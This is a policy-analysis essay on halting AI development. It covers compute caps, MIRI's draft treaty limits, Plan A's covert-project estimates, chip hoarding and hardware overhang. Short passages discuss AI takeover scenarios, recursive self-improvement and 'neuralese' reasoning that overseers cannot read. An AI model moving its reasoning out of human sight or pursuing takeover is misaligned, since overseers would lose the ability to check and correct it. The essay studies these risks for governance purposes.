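The arguments that don't rely on data are also fairly evenly matched. Whitfill and Wu, who cite Tom Davidson's 2025 summary of the dispute, say that better researchers can choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. Sceptics answer that someone must eventually test the ideas at full size. The sceptics' argument is weaker for a halt than for a company trying to build the best model in the world, because someone who wants a method that works on little hardware can test it at full size on little hardware.

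In the second version, the number of useful experiments is research compute divided by the size of the largest training runs. Some proposals would limit the size of training runs but let companies keep buying chips. Research compute would then grow while the largest runs stayed the same size, so researchers could run more and more experiments at the largest permitted size. The limit would still keep models smaller, but it could speed up the search for better methods at that size.

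### Whether a cap would make efficient designs arrive sooner

Some critics of a pause go further and say that a cap on compute would bring dangerous AI closer. They argue that companies now put their money and talent into making existing designs bigger. Under a cap, the same people would look for better designs, which may be what is still needed to build dangerous AI.

Limits on compute probably wouldn't speed up the overall search for cheaper methods. Companies already have a strong reason to look for them, because a method that halves the cost of training is worth as much to them as twice as many chips. They can also look for them now, with more chips than they would have under a cap. A participant in the discussion of the Sanders bill explained that companies might still look wasteful because researchers probably choose the experiments that give the fastest progress per month, even when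 others would teach them more per FLOP. With fewer chips, researchers would favor experiments that teach them more per FLOP, so progress would still slow, but by a smaller proportion than the cut in compute.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, came to a similar view when it considered what would happen if growth in computing slowed for economic reasons. It expected more efficient methods to keep AI advancing, but not to make up fully for the slowdown. It also expected researchers to rely less on adding compute and to turn towards systems for specific uses, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. That shift would only partly help a halt, because specialised systems can need little compute, as the DNA model Evo did.

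A narrower and more plausible claim is that a cap could slow AI as a whole and still speed up work on methods that need little hardware. Barnett himself considers it plausible that strong caps would push researchers towards innovations that take less compute to develop and are most useful in small systems. Such innovations would gradually weaken a cap by increasing what developers can do with the compute it allows.

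The AI Futures figures allow a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose a cap leads five times as many people to work on small-scale methods. If a hundred times as much labour gives three times the research effort, five times as much gives about 1.5 times. If the cap stops only large training runs, those people keep their chips for experiments and find methods that need less compute sooner than they would have without the cap. If the cap also takes away nine-tenths of their experiment compute, research effort falls by a factor of 2.5, and the combined result is about 0.6 times the original pace. The exact numbers aren't very reliable, but a cap is much more likely to backfire if it doesn't limit the compute people can use for experiments.

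DeepSeek built very efficient models while American export controls limited the chips that Chinese companies could buy. People often cite this as proof that scarcity leads to efficiency, but it suggests only that a moderate shortage doesn't stop a good laboratory from finding more efficient methods. DeepSeek also used a lot of compute to develop its methods. Of the eight innovations on Barnett's list that took the most compute, four are DeepSeek's, and each of these took between 9×10^22 and 1.7×10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek had fewer chips than its American rivals but still far more than a tight cap would allow.

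### Research that needs only inference

A cap on training matters much less once an AI system can do research, because, as Barnett argues in *The Closing Window*, it can improve methods just by running. Developers can run more copies of it on chips they already have, and every improvement in efficiency lets the same chips run more copies still. Whitfill and Wu express this as

AI researchers = (efficiency of methods × inference compute) ÷ compute needed per researcher

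A freeze on chips keeps inference compute fixed, but efficiency can still improve, so the same hardware can run a growing number of AI systems doing research.

If the elasticity is below 1, the extra AI researchers run out of chips for experiments and progress levels off, unless discoveries make further discoveries easier even with no extra research effort. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because progress could then already explode with a fixed number of human researchers. If the elasticity is above 1, progress can keep accelerating. It does so if doubling the efficiency of methods more than doubles the speed of further improvement, after accounting for both the extra AI researchers and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

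Cunningham and colleagues have tried to work out how close AI is to that point. They define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress speeding up with no growth in training compute, human labour or other outside inputs, which is roughly the situation a halt on hardware would create. They calculate that it begins when a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. From companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers, they estimate that each point has added about 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents. At that rate, progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow over time. But they call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the figure has been rising.

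A burst of progress on fixed hardware could also be short. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that take little computing power to check, such as making a model run faster, and least with new model designs, which someone has to train and compare. Some of the easily checked improvements can yield only limited gains. If a program already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed, research can at most double its speed.

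These improvements would still matter a good deal to a halt. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and test programs, found changes that cut the training time of a language model by 1 per cent. The nine innovations on Barnett's list that took almost no computation are mostly of the same kind, though several needed many chips to test. Developers can also improve the software around a model, such as programs that let it use tools and work on long tasks, by testing changes on a model they already have. A ban on new data centres or large training runs would hardly affect any of this work.

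Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much inference compute they use for research, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models when AI labour can take over from human researchers, leaves out experiment compute but acknowledges that a shortage of it could prevent an intelligence explosion. An inspector would also have trouble telling research from customer use, because a cluster running ten thousand AI researchers may look much like one answering customers' questions. A freeze would let owners keep the chips used for either purpose.

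## Where a halt would draw the line, and what it would leave outside

Anyone drafting a halt has to decide which training runs to forbid and which hardware to inspect. Two detailed designs differ most in how they deal with hardware that inspectors would miss. MIRI's draft treaty sets a fixed limit on training compute, in the hope that nobody can build a superintelligence with less. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, from July 2026, accepts that a government might secretly keep hundreds of thousands of chips. It relies on everyone else having so many more that the secret project falls behind.

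### MIRI's limits

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a full treaty text for a coalition led by the United States and China. The halt would last until people can build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. Its main limits are:

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | up to 10^22 FLOP | free |
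| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | inspectors from both countries must approve it first |
| Training a new model | above 10^24 FLOP | forbidden |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | above 10^23 FLOP | forbidden |
| Keeping a group of linked chips | above 16 H100e | only in a registered facility open to inspectors |

A technical body could make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine.

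Older models have their own limit, 10^23 FLOP of further training, because 50 to 100 of them had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Governments can't stop people from using the many that have public weights, but they can forbid large changes to them. The limit still allows a lot of further training. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it would be enough for about 340 billion tokens, or 1 per cent of what the model originally trained on.

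Owners would have 120 days to register their chips. Chips count as linked if they are in the same place, are joined by very fast connections, or work together on one job. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would be over the limit. Inspectors would have to visit in person, because chips that governments could reliably monitor remotely might take another two to five years to develop.

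Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and 730 days to reach 10^24. They assume that the chips run at half their top speed on 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers used for its usual rating. This gives the same times as running on 16-bit numbers at full speed. At a more realistic 40 per cent of 16-bit speed, reaching 10^24 FLOP would take five years.

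The hardware limit therefore helps enforce the ban at 10^24 FLOP but does little to enforce the approval rule at 10^22. Someone with 16 unregistered H100s could pass 10^22 in a week or so without any inspector knowing.

### Why 10^24 and 10^22

MIRI says that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. Researchers have "scaling laws", formulas that predict how a model's errors in predicting text will fall as its training compute grows. But nobody can tell from a lower error rate whether the model can design a virus or run a research project. The formulas also assume fixed methods and data, both of which are improving quickly.

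MIRI can't calculate a safe limit, so it chose a cautious one of 10^24 FLOP. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake hard. A training run of that size cost about a million dollars in 2025, and the limit would already have excluded near-frontier models such as DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4×10^24 FLOP. MIRI didn't think the models of 2025 could cause a catastrophe, but it thought AI might be only a couple of years from doing AI research by itself.

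MIRI is betting that runs below its higher threshold, 10^24 FLOP, can't produce a superintelligence with the methods and data that exist when the treaty begins. Inspectors would allow only techniques from an approved list in runs above the lower threshold, 10^22, so someone with a newly discovered, illegal method would have to stay below it or hide the run. MIRI is therefore also betting that runs below 10^22 can't produce a superintelligence even with illegally improved methods.

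The first gamble gets riskier the longer governments negotiate. MIRI imagined the treaty taking effect one to two years later, and Scher's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls 20× a year. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP would be enough after one year to train a model as capable as one that had needed 2×10^25, and after two years to match one that had needed 4×10^26, nearly Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. At the older estimate of 3× a year, the equivalent after two years would be only 9×10^24. If the faster rate is right, a limit chosen to keep new models below the 2025 frontier might no longer do so by the time it became law.

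The treaty lets officials lower the limits. The head of the technical body could change them immediately in an emergency, but after thirty days both the United States and China would have to agree to the change. Either government could therefore keep an outdated limit in place.

The second gamble looks safe with today's methods. Scher and colleagues say that models trained on about 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed harmless, and small language models such as K2-Horizon's support this. Evo, which helped researchers design working viruses that infect bacteria, is a partial exception. Training it took about 10^22 FLOP, so a slightly smaller model of the same kind would need no approval.

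A halt that leaves small clusters unregistered could fail if someone found a much better way to train AI. Byrnes expects future AI to train on about 2×10^22 FLOP. A training run of that size would require approval, but 16 unregistered H100s could finish it in 15 days at MIRI's assumed speed.

### Existing legal thresholds

MIRI's limit is far below the thresholds in current law. The EU AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and California's SB 53 uses 10^26, including later fine-tuning, to define a "frontier model". The EU law requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of these models, and the California law requires them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither law forbids training the models.

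Both laws have met political resistance. In July 2026 the European Union postponed its duties for high-risk uses of AI, which are separate from its duties on large general-purpose models, The National Law Review reported. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws such as California's, but an order can't repeal a state law.

The same reader suspected that legislators had chosen the thresholds for political reasons rather than through safety analysis, and warned that people might dismiss a much lower limit for the same reason. Scher and colleagues answer this kind of objection with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits below what the naval powers already had and made them scrap dozens of large warships. The treaty shows that governments can agree to give up weapons they already have. But each navy could count its rivals' battleships, and chips are much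 harder to count.

The legal thresholds cover more models each year even if nobody changes them. The first model that Epoch AI recorded above 10^26 FLOP was Grok 3, in February 2025. Epoch projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

### The clusters inspectors could find

MIRI's treaty bans runs above 10^24 FLOP everywhere, but inspectors can enforce the ban only on computers they know about. Scher and colleagues give rough opinions on how hard it would be to find clusters of different sizes. The last column shows how long each cluster would take to perform 10^24 FLOP at 40 per cent of its top speed.

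| Cluster | How hard to find, according to Scher and colleagues | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | easy | 7 hours |
| 10,000 H100s | probably fairly easy | 3 days |
| 1,000 H100s | unclear | 29 days |
| 100 H100s | quite difficult below about this size | 10 months |
| 16 H100s | challenging | 5 years |

A cluster of 100 to 1,000 H100s could break the ban in less than a year, and inspectors might miss it. MIRI says that even clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably. It set the registration limit that low partly to leave a wide margin. Anyone trying to finish a forbidden run in a few months would have to acquire many times more unregistered chips than the limit allows.

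Governments would therefore have to track chips as well as look for buildings. Developers are also getting better at spreading a training run over several sites, which makes the size of any one building a poorer guide to the size of the run. Under the treaty, new chips would be monitored from the factory until they were in a registered facility. To track existing chips, governments would use sales records, interviews with technicians, tips from whistleblowers and police investigations.

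These methods work best when the government wants to find the chips. Scher and colleagues call it a significant challenge to show that a country isn't running its own secret project, because its police and officials would help hide it. They also propose intelligence gathering and surprise inspections to detect such projects, but don't estimate how many chips a determined government could hide.

### The covert project in Plan A

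In a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree to slow down AI development, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The deal begins about a year before AI can fully automate coding. By the start of 2029, the world has computing power equivalent to about 200 million H100 chips, about half of it used for AI research and development, and a covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000. Legal developers can keep adding chips under inspection.

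A supplement to the scenario considers a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal, and assumes that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. The project's 80 per cent interval for how much China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation is 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute. With 200 million H100e in the world, that is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. One author gives a middle estimate of 0.5 per cent, or a million H100e, and thinks a secret American project could probably divert about as much.

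The scenario's 500,000 is towards the low end of that range. A different figure, 1.5 million, came up in a discussion of the supplement, but one author explained that it didn't yet allow for the chance that someone would detect the project. The group says its members had different intuitions about this and are still very uncertain. Even if governments tracked 98.5 per cent of chips, as Plan A expects, 3 million H100e would remain untracked.

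Chip smuggling into China makes an estimate in the hundreds of thousands plausible. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into the country by the end of 2025 in violation of American export controls, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations accounted for nearly 300,000 of these, so investigators may have missed more than half.

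Relative to the world's stock, the smuggling was much larger than Plan A's covert project. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had around 20 million H100e in April 2026, so the 660,000 smuggled would be about 3 per cent, compared with 0.25 per cent in the scenario. But smugglers only had to get the chips past American export controls, and buyers in China could openly put them in data centres. Under Plan A, inspectors would look for hidden chips in both countries. The deal should make diversion harder, but nobody has tested whether it could do so by a factor of twelve.

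### How slow a covert project would be

Plan A's covert project would have far more compute than MIRI's treaty allows. At 40 per cent of top speed, 500,000 H100s do about 6×10^27 FLOP in a year, more than 6,000 times the threshold above which MIRI would ban a single training run. The table shows how long it would take to meet several of the compute requirements discussed so far.

| Compute required | Where the figure comes from | 16 H100s | 500,000 H100s |
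|---|---|---|---|
| 6×10^22 FLOP | twenty years of a brain, at Byrnes's speed | 4 months | 5 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI's ban | 5 years | 1.4 hours |
| 5×10^26 FLOP | Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 | 2,500 years | 29 days |
| 10^30 FLOP | a brain-speed system at Karnofsky's ratio of training to running | 5 million years | 160 years |

The authors expect the covert project to fall behind because compute is one of the main drivers of progress, and the project has far less of it than legal developers. It has half a million H100e, while legal developers use about 100 million for research and development, 200 times as much.

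The group's rule for experiments suggests a smaller handicap than that ratio implies. If ten times the experiment compute gives 2.5 times the research effort, 200 times gives only about eight times. A covert project with equally good staff would then get about an eighth as much research done as legal developers working at full speed. This is a crude extrapolation, and it leaves out the big advantage legal developers would get from larger training runs. But Plan A restricts the legal developers' research, so they wouldn't be working at full speed, while the covert project would have no such restrictions.

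A reader raised the more basic objection that 1.5 million H100e could run more than a million human brains if 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for each, which Carlsmith considers more likely than not. The reader imagined a secret project using some of that computing power to run a simulated person at 100 times normal speed, giving it 25 years of education in three months, and then training copies of it in thousands of different skills.

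One author replied that the comparison supports Plan A, because the plan has legal developers advance by adding chips, which don't leak to covert projects the way ideas do. That is a reasonable argument about how to keep the legal developers ahead, but it doesn't answer the objection. If 500,000 H100s are enough to build a superintelligence, the covert project can build one even if others have 200 times as many chips.

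A lead would help the legal developers only if they could use it. They might have built safe, more capable AI that could defend against the covert project's system, or their governments might have found the project and shut it down. The authors expect to be very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, because of better lie detectors and ways to monitor computers without revealing private data. Until then, they rely on a covert project needing years to achieve its aims.

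How many years a project could keep running depends partly on how long its chips last. Five hundred thousand H100s running from 2029 to 2040 would do about 7×10^28 FLOP. One reader thought GPUs mostly wear out after about five years, in which case a project that couldn't replace them would do about 3×10^28. Either total would be enough for dozens of training runs the size of Grok 4's, but neither would reach the 10^30 in the table without better methods.

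One of the plan's authors estimates a risk of around 20 per cent that a covert project will overtake the deal, or get close enough to force the other side to respond. In readers' discussions of the plan, one person put the chance that spies would discover such a project at more than 70 per cent. Some also thought that governments frightened enough to sign the deal wouldn't want to cheat. Another replied that each government could still gain an advantage by building a slightly more powerful AI than its rival's, so fear of AI would lead them to agree on a lower limit but not necessarily to obey it.

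If dangerous AI needs little compute, MIRI's absolute limit is more suitable than a plan to keep one side ahead, because it tries to keep everyone below a fixed amount. But it would have to be enforced much more thoroughly. A government that hid 0.5 per cent of today's 20 million H100e would have 100,000, enough to do 10^24 FLOP in seven hours. Only intelligence agencies and the threat of sanctions or force would stop such a project, since the written limit would stop only developers who obey the law.

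If the requirement is 10^29 FLOP or more, Plan A can tolerate for a decade a covert project of the expected size. If it is between 10^24 and 10^28, MIRI's limit still forbids the dangerous runs, but enforcing it requires detecting clusters much smaller than Plan A's covert project. Below 10^24, even MIRI's limit allows a dangerous run. Preventing one would then depend on inspectors recognising the danger during an approved run, and on nobody using unregistered chips.

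### Restrictions on research

MIRI combines its hardware limits with a ban on research that would advance frontier AI, partly because the limits alone can't stop that research. About half of the inventions Barnett studied needed hardware no faster than eight H100s, and nobody would have to register a cluster that size. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but give three reasons for doing it here.

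The most predictable reason is that the compute requirement falls steadily. If it falls 3× a year, inspectors would have to watch clusters down to a third of the previous year's size to give the same assurance. The second reason is that progress sometimes comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer reduced compute needs 7.2×, which is about two years of normal progress. Gundlach and colleagues' later figure of 77× for large runs would be about four years' worth. The third is that another approach to AI might need much less compute from the start, in which case the limits would be too high as soon as someone discovered it.

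Governments would enforce the ban by protecting whistleblowers, gathering intelligence and interviewing the people with the skills to do the work, who probably number only in the thousands or tens of thousands. The approved list of techniques would also help, because anyone who proposed an unfamiliar method for a monitored run would reveal that someone had been doing forbidden research.

This covers language-model researchers better than the university groups and start-ups that Byrnes thinks might find the brain's learning method. Members of those groups may not be among the tens of thousands on the governments' list, and they could test their ideas in runs below 10^22 FLOP, which nobody checks. The approved list also applies only to training, so it wouldn't stop people from getting more out of existing models with better prompts or software.

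Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach. It slows dangerous research but makes developers publish their training code and methods. Companies then have less reason to invent new methods, since rivals can copy them immediately. According to an article on Plan A in Planned Obsolescence, a blog on advanced AI, the idea is appealing because outsiders can see what developers are doing and argue for stopping the parts that look dangerous.

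Publication also helps secret projects. One Plan A author estimates that if developers published their methods, 38 per cent of progress would leak to a covert project in a usable form. That would fall to 24 per cent if only selected auditors saw the methods and issued edited reports, and to 7 per cent under strict secrecy. But with full publication, the public and governments would get about 90 per cent of the information relevant to safety decisions, compared with 40 per cent from edited reports and essentially none under strict secrecy. These are one person's guesses, and they assume that better methods and data account for half of progress and training compute for the other half. If a new method made large clusters unnecessary, the share that leaked would be much higher.

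One participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan objected to publication, arguing that limits on giant clusters might not prevent extinction if researchers can still share ideas until one of them publishes a method that works on modest hardware. The participant proposed instead to require security clearances and make it a crime to spread advanced methods, as the United States has done with military radar and nuclear weapons. The United States and China would place officials in each other's laboratories so that neither country thought the other was using secrecy to get ahead.

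Someone else asked what would happen if researchers then found the method. Both governments would know it, and if it needed little hardware, each could run a superintelligence without the other finding out. The deal would hold only if both were too afraid of AI to use it, even when they suspected the other side of using it. The person who had proposed secrecy agreed that this would be very bad and put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95 per cent, but still wanted the delay that secrecy would bring.

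One of Plan A's authors was open to stricter rules if enough political support appeared, but worried that limits on what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. That is a drawback if dangerous AI needs a lot of compute, because governments would have years to use what they learned from researchers. But if a method that needs little compute is close, publishing the work that leads to it could end the halt.

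Plan A*, an intermediate proposal in the same discussion, would heavily restrict the supply of chips and let research on methods continue more slowly. Its proposer thought this might gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures. That seems optimistic compared with the AI Futures Project's own model, in which a freeze in 2027 delays the automated coder by nine years. But a freeze lets companies keep all their existing chips, and heavier restrictions could produce a longer delay.

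### Home computers

Neither the research rules nor the hardware limits in MIRI's treaty would bring inspectors into people's homes. Based on the speed figure Byrnes uses, an RTX 4090 gaming card is about a twelfth as fast as an H100, and governments would make only "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. Gaming cards could count towards the 16-H100 limit if someone linked enough of them together, but a person who owns one or two would be outside the system.

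Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers if methods kept improving until those computers were enough for dangerous AI, and they think it would be wrong to try.

Suppose that 16 H100s were exactly the right limit when the treaty began, and that the research ban then failed. If the compute requirement fell 3× a year, the limit would have to drop to a single H100 after two and a half years and to a single RTX 4090 after just under five. At Scher's rate of 20× a year, it would have to reach those levels after 11 months and 21 months. These periods would be longer if most progress depends on large runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found. One participant in the Plan A discussion thought that about 90 per cent of progress on methods depends on scale. The participant agreed that Plan A mostly leaves out the possibility of a small laboratory finding a way to build superintelligence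 with little computing power, and thought this was right.

Arms control treaties have exempted unverifiable activities before. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground because governments couldn't reliably detect them there. The treaty was still worth having, since each test it prevented reduced the total. Exempting home computers from a halt would be much less tolerable if one machine were enough to train a superintelligence, because a single success could cause the catastrophe the halt was meant to prevent.

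A reader of MIRI's explanation thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough for dangerous AI. An RTX 4090 running at full speed could do that much computation in two weeks. The reader considered a limit that low too impractical to enforce and argued that no plan should depend on one. MIRI's treaty would therefore have to stop the research before anyone found a way to build dangerous AI with so little computation, because its limits on chips would be useless afterwards.

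## Hardware that accumulates during a pause

A pause on training might not stop chip production. If companies keep buying chips while larger training runs are banned, AI could quickly become much more capable once the pause ends. People who worry about this call the stored-up potential an overhang, and some conclude that a temporary pause would be more dangerous than no pause.

Suppose governments ban training runs above 5×10^26 FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's, and lift the ban after five years. During the ban, companies keep adding chips to serve customers with the models they already have. The world's AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6× in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* (2026), and five years at that rate would multiply it by about 120. When the ban ends, a company that has kept its share of the chips can start a run of 6×10^28 FLOP. Without the ban, it would have trained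 several models of intermediate size first, and people would have had time to test each one and adapt to it.

The size of the jump depends heavily on how long the pause lasts. The March 2023 open letter asked for a six-month pause, during which capacity would grow only about 1.6× at the same rate.

A month before that letter, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had used the overhang as an argument for reaching AGI sooner. He wrote that shorter timelines were more likely to lead to a slow takeoff because there would be less of a compute overhang. In September 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose made a similar point against a pause in an online debate. Her main worry was global tyranny, which she thought had a 30 to 40 per cent chance of resulting from a worldwide pause, if governments could enforce one at all. She ranked a faster takeoff second.

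Another participant agreed that pausing temporarily and then removing every limit would make a fast takeoff more likely, but said that nobody was proposing this and that the pause would last only until governments had stronger international rules to replace it. Belrose answered that supporters of a pause couldn't assume governments would adopt those rules, and had to consider whether a pause that failed to produce them would be worse than no pause.

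### Whether AI would catch up

Zach Stein-Perlman analysed the disagreement in *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), written for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. He argues that a limit on training compute causes a later burst of progress only if the limit ends suddenly or developers find a way round it, and AI then catches up with where it would have been without the limit.

He compares two simple models of catching up after a pause. In one, developers quickly make up the progress they missed. In the other, progress restarts at its old rate, so a two-year pause leaves AI permanently two years behind where it would have been. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between, but doesn't know where.

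One of his test questions is how good a model trained in 2018 with as much compute as GPT-4 would have been. At the usual baseline for algorithmic progress, 3× a year, it would have been roughly as good as a model trained in 2023 with 9×10^22 FLOP, which is less than a third of what GPT-3 took. So extra chips wouldn't let AI catch up completely unless researchers also kept improving their methods during the pause.

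AI Impacts gives other reasons to expect only partial catching up after a pause. Developers learn from each training run, so a run of 10^28 FLOP goes better for a company that did one of 10^27 the year before. A pause would interrupt this learning. It would also interrupt the flow of revenue, investment, staff and data that new models bring in, and the help they give with research.

Building the data centres takes time too. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in the scale of a computing project adds about a year to the time from starting it to having a finished product. A company that already owned enough chips could avoid most of that delay.

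A limit might end suddenly because it expires, a court strikes it down, or a government becomes alarmed by a rival's progress. Stein-Perlman suggests planning for the end in advance, perhaps with a ceiling that rises gradually. In the five-year example, a ceiling that rose 3× a year would spread the 120-fold jump over more than four years. A planned ending only works if the government that wanted the limit is still in charge of lifting it.

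The number of chips that would accumulate is also uncertain. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the largest training systems have been growing 3.55× a year, mostly because companies keep spending more on them. If spending levelled off, they would grow only 1.4× a year, as chips improved for the same price. Five years of growth would multiply their size by 560 at the faster rate and by about 5 at the slower one. Investors who expected a long pause might well stop increasing their spending, although companies would still need chips to run existing models.

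Lawmakers can directly influence how much hardware accumulates during a pause. A moratorium on new data centres, like the one Senator Sanders proposed, would leave a much smaller overhang than a ban on large training runs alone.

### Overhangs in other technologies

If overhangs were common, other technologies should have produced some. For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause with an outside cause, such as a war or a law, followed by rapid growth back to the old trend. He found no good example.

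The closest example was the land speed record, which hardly improved between 1939 and 1963. The Second World War diverted industry to other work, but engineers kept improving engines and developed the jet. Private buyers couldn't easily get jet engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. The record then rose very quickly for two years, but didn't quite return to its pre-war trend before progress stopped again.

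The graph for optical cables looks more like an overhang, but the pause had a technical cause. Engineers needed three changes to work together before they could make the next generation of cable, and progress jumped when they did. Heninger also considered alcohol, which the United States banned from 1920 to 1933. He couldn't find usable data on production costs, but people drank less after the ban than before it, so there is no sign that alcohol suddenly became much cheaper. The American navy between the world wars came up as another possible case in the discussion of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, though the size of a navy depends mostly on international politics.

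Heninger suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences temporarily stopped experiments that combine DNA from different organisms, and the rules that followed were stricter than those before the ban. Investors and researchers also move to other fields during a ban, and researchers are slow to come back. And if a technology is one of the main uses for a component, banning the technology reduces demand for the component, which then improves more slowly. This applies to AI, because AI companies buy so many of the most advanced chips.

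A reader of AI Impacts objected that most technologies advance through research on the technology itself, whereas AI may depend mainly on compute, which will get cheaper whether or not there is a pause. The land speed record supports this objection. Speed depended mainly on engines, which improved because air forces and airlines wanted better ones. AI seems to be an intermediate case, since it depends heavily on chips but chipmakers also depend heavily on AI. Heninger's search is a good reason not to assume that AI would catch up fully, but it can't rule out a large jump. He still considers an overhang plausible, but not the most likely result of a pause.

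### How the compute requirement changes the argument

More chips make the end of a pause more dangerous if they allow a training run that was previously out of reach. That depends on how much compute a dangerous system needs. The table assumes that a developer has a million H100e, which run at 40 per cent of top speed, and that its stock grows 2.6× a year through a five-year pause.

| Compute required | Training time before the pause | Training time after the pause |
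|---|---|---|
| 6×10^22 FLOP (twenty years of a brain, at Byrnes's speed) | 2.5 minutes | 1 second |
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's limit) | 42 minutes | 21 seconds |
| 5×10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 14 days | 3 hours |
| 10^28 FLOP | 10 months | 2.4 days |
| 10^30 FLOP | 79 years | 8 months |

In the top three rows, the developer already has far more chips than it needs and lacks only the right method, which extra chips don't supply. In the last row, five years of chip growth turns an impossible run into one that a company could finish in less than a year. The overhang argument is therefore strongest if dangerous AI needs somewhat more computing power than today's clusters can provide, because each year of chip production then makes the run more feasible.

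Byrnes, who thinks one gaming card could probably run a human-level AGI, believes the overhang already exists. He therefore sees little sense in hurrying to build AGI before more chips accumulate. At his ceiling of 10^14 FLOP/s per copy, the world's 20 million H100e could already run about 200 million copies, if memory allowed. Five more years of growth at 2.6× a year would raise that to 24 billion. The extra copies could make a sudden takeover faster, but 200 million AI scientists working without rest would be enough to cause one.

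Better methods can accumulate during a pause, just as chips can. If the computing requirement started at 10^30 FLOP and fell by a factor of three each year, it would reach 4×10^27 FLOP after five years. The developer in the table could then finish the run in four months on its original chips. Freezing chip production would therefore not prevent a jump at the end of a pause unless research also slowed down.

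### The "dry tinder" objection to Plan A

Plan A brought the overhang back to the centre of the debate in July 2026. It would hold back software improvements from about 2030, just before AI could rapidly improve itself, but let hardware keep growing. Plan A projects that the stock of chips will grow about 5× a year until 2033, then much more slowly until 2040. The stock would be roughly 100 times larger by 2033, and 100 times larger again by 2040.

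The authors want progress to come from hardware for several reasons besides the risk that better software would leak to secret projects. Developers could use the extra chips to run AI systems that work on safety. They could also use methods that are safer but less efficient. For example, many models now reason in written words, which people can read to check what the model is doing. A model might reason more efficiently in streams of numbers that nobody can read, which researchers call "neuralese". With plenty of chips, developers could ban neuralese and still get the capabilities they want.

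Tom Davidson had raised the problem of accumulating chips when he read a draft, and he later set it out in full for Forethought. His *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) compares the plan to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood. If the deal broke down, the two countries could resume improving software with a hundred or ten thousand times as many chips as they had in 2030.

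Forethought calculates the danger from the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times faster. Two tenfold increases would therefore make it about 25 times faster (5^2), and four would make it about 600 times faster (5^4). The last column of the table uses the project's lower estimate for experiments alone, that ten times the compute gives 2.5 times the research effort.

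| Deal breaks down in | Chips compared with 2030 | A one-year explosion would take, at 5× per tenfold | At 2.5× per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 2 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 9 days |

The higher figure presumably includes the effect of the additional AI researchers that the extra chips could run. Governments would have very little time to react even at the lower figure.

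A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* doubted that more chips could compress a year into a day. If an experiment takes a week to give a result, researchers have to wait a week however many chips they have. They might learn to avoid such experiments, but they would have to do it immediately and without mistakes. This is a good reason to distrust the 14-hour figure. Such delays might also stretch the two weeks to a few months, but that would still be far too fast for a treaty or a new law.

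Another commenter thought that language models learn new skills too slowly to cause an intelligence explosion soon, and that the main danger is the hardware they lead companies to buy. Human researchers might eventually find a better kind of AI, and they would then have an enormous stock of chips to run it on. One reply to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* defended the plan's forecasts by pointing out that few big design improvements have worked with far less compute than the largest runs use. But under Plan A, even a method that needed thousands of times more compute than anyone had in 2030 could be dangerous, because developers would be able to use it by 2040.

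Published methods that officials had banned as too dangerous would build up alongside the chips, and a country that broke the deal could apply them all at once. The number of companies and countries with enough chips and knowledge to start an intelligence explosion would also rise through the 2030s. Forethought thinks this would make the deal less stable, because a government that suspected a rival of cheating would be tempted to act first.

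How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without the deal. If an intelligence explosion were 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, making it faster could add little to the risk. But if a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction were 10 per cent, Plan A could create a new danger.

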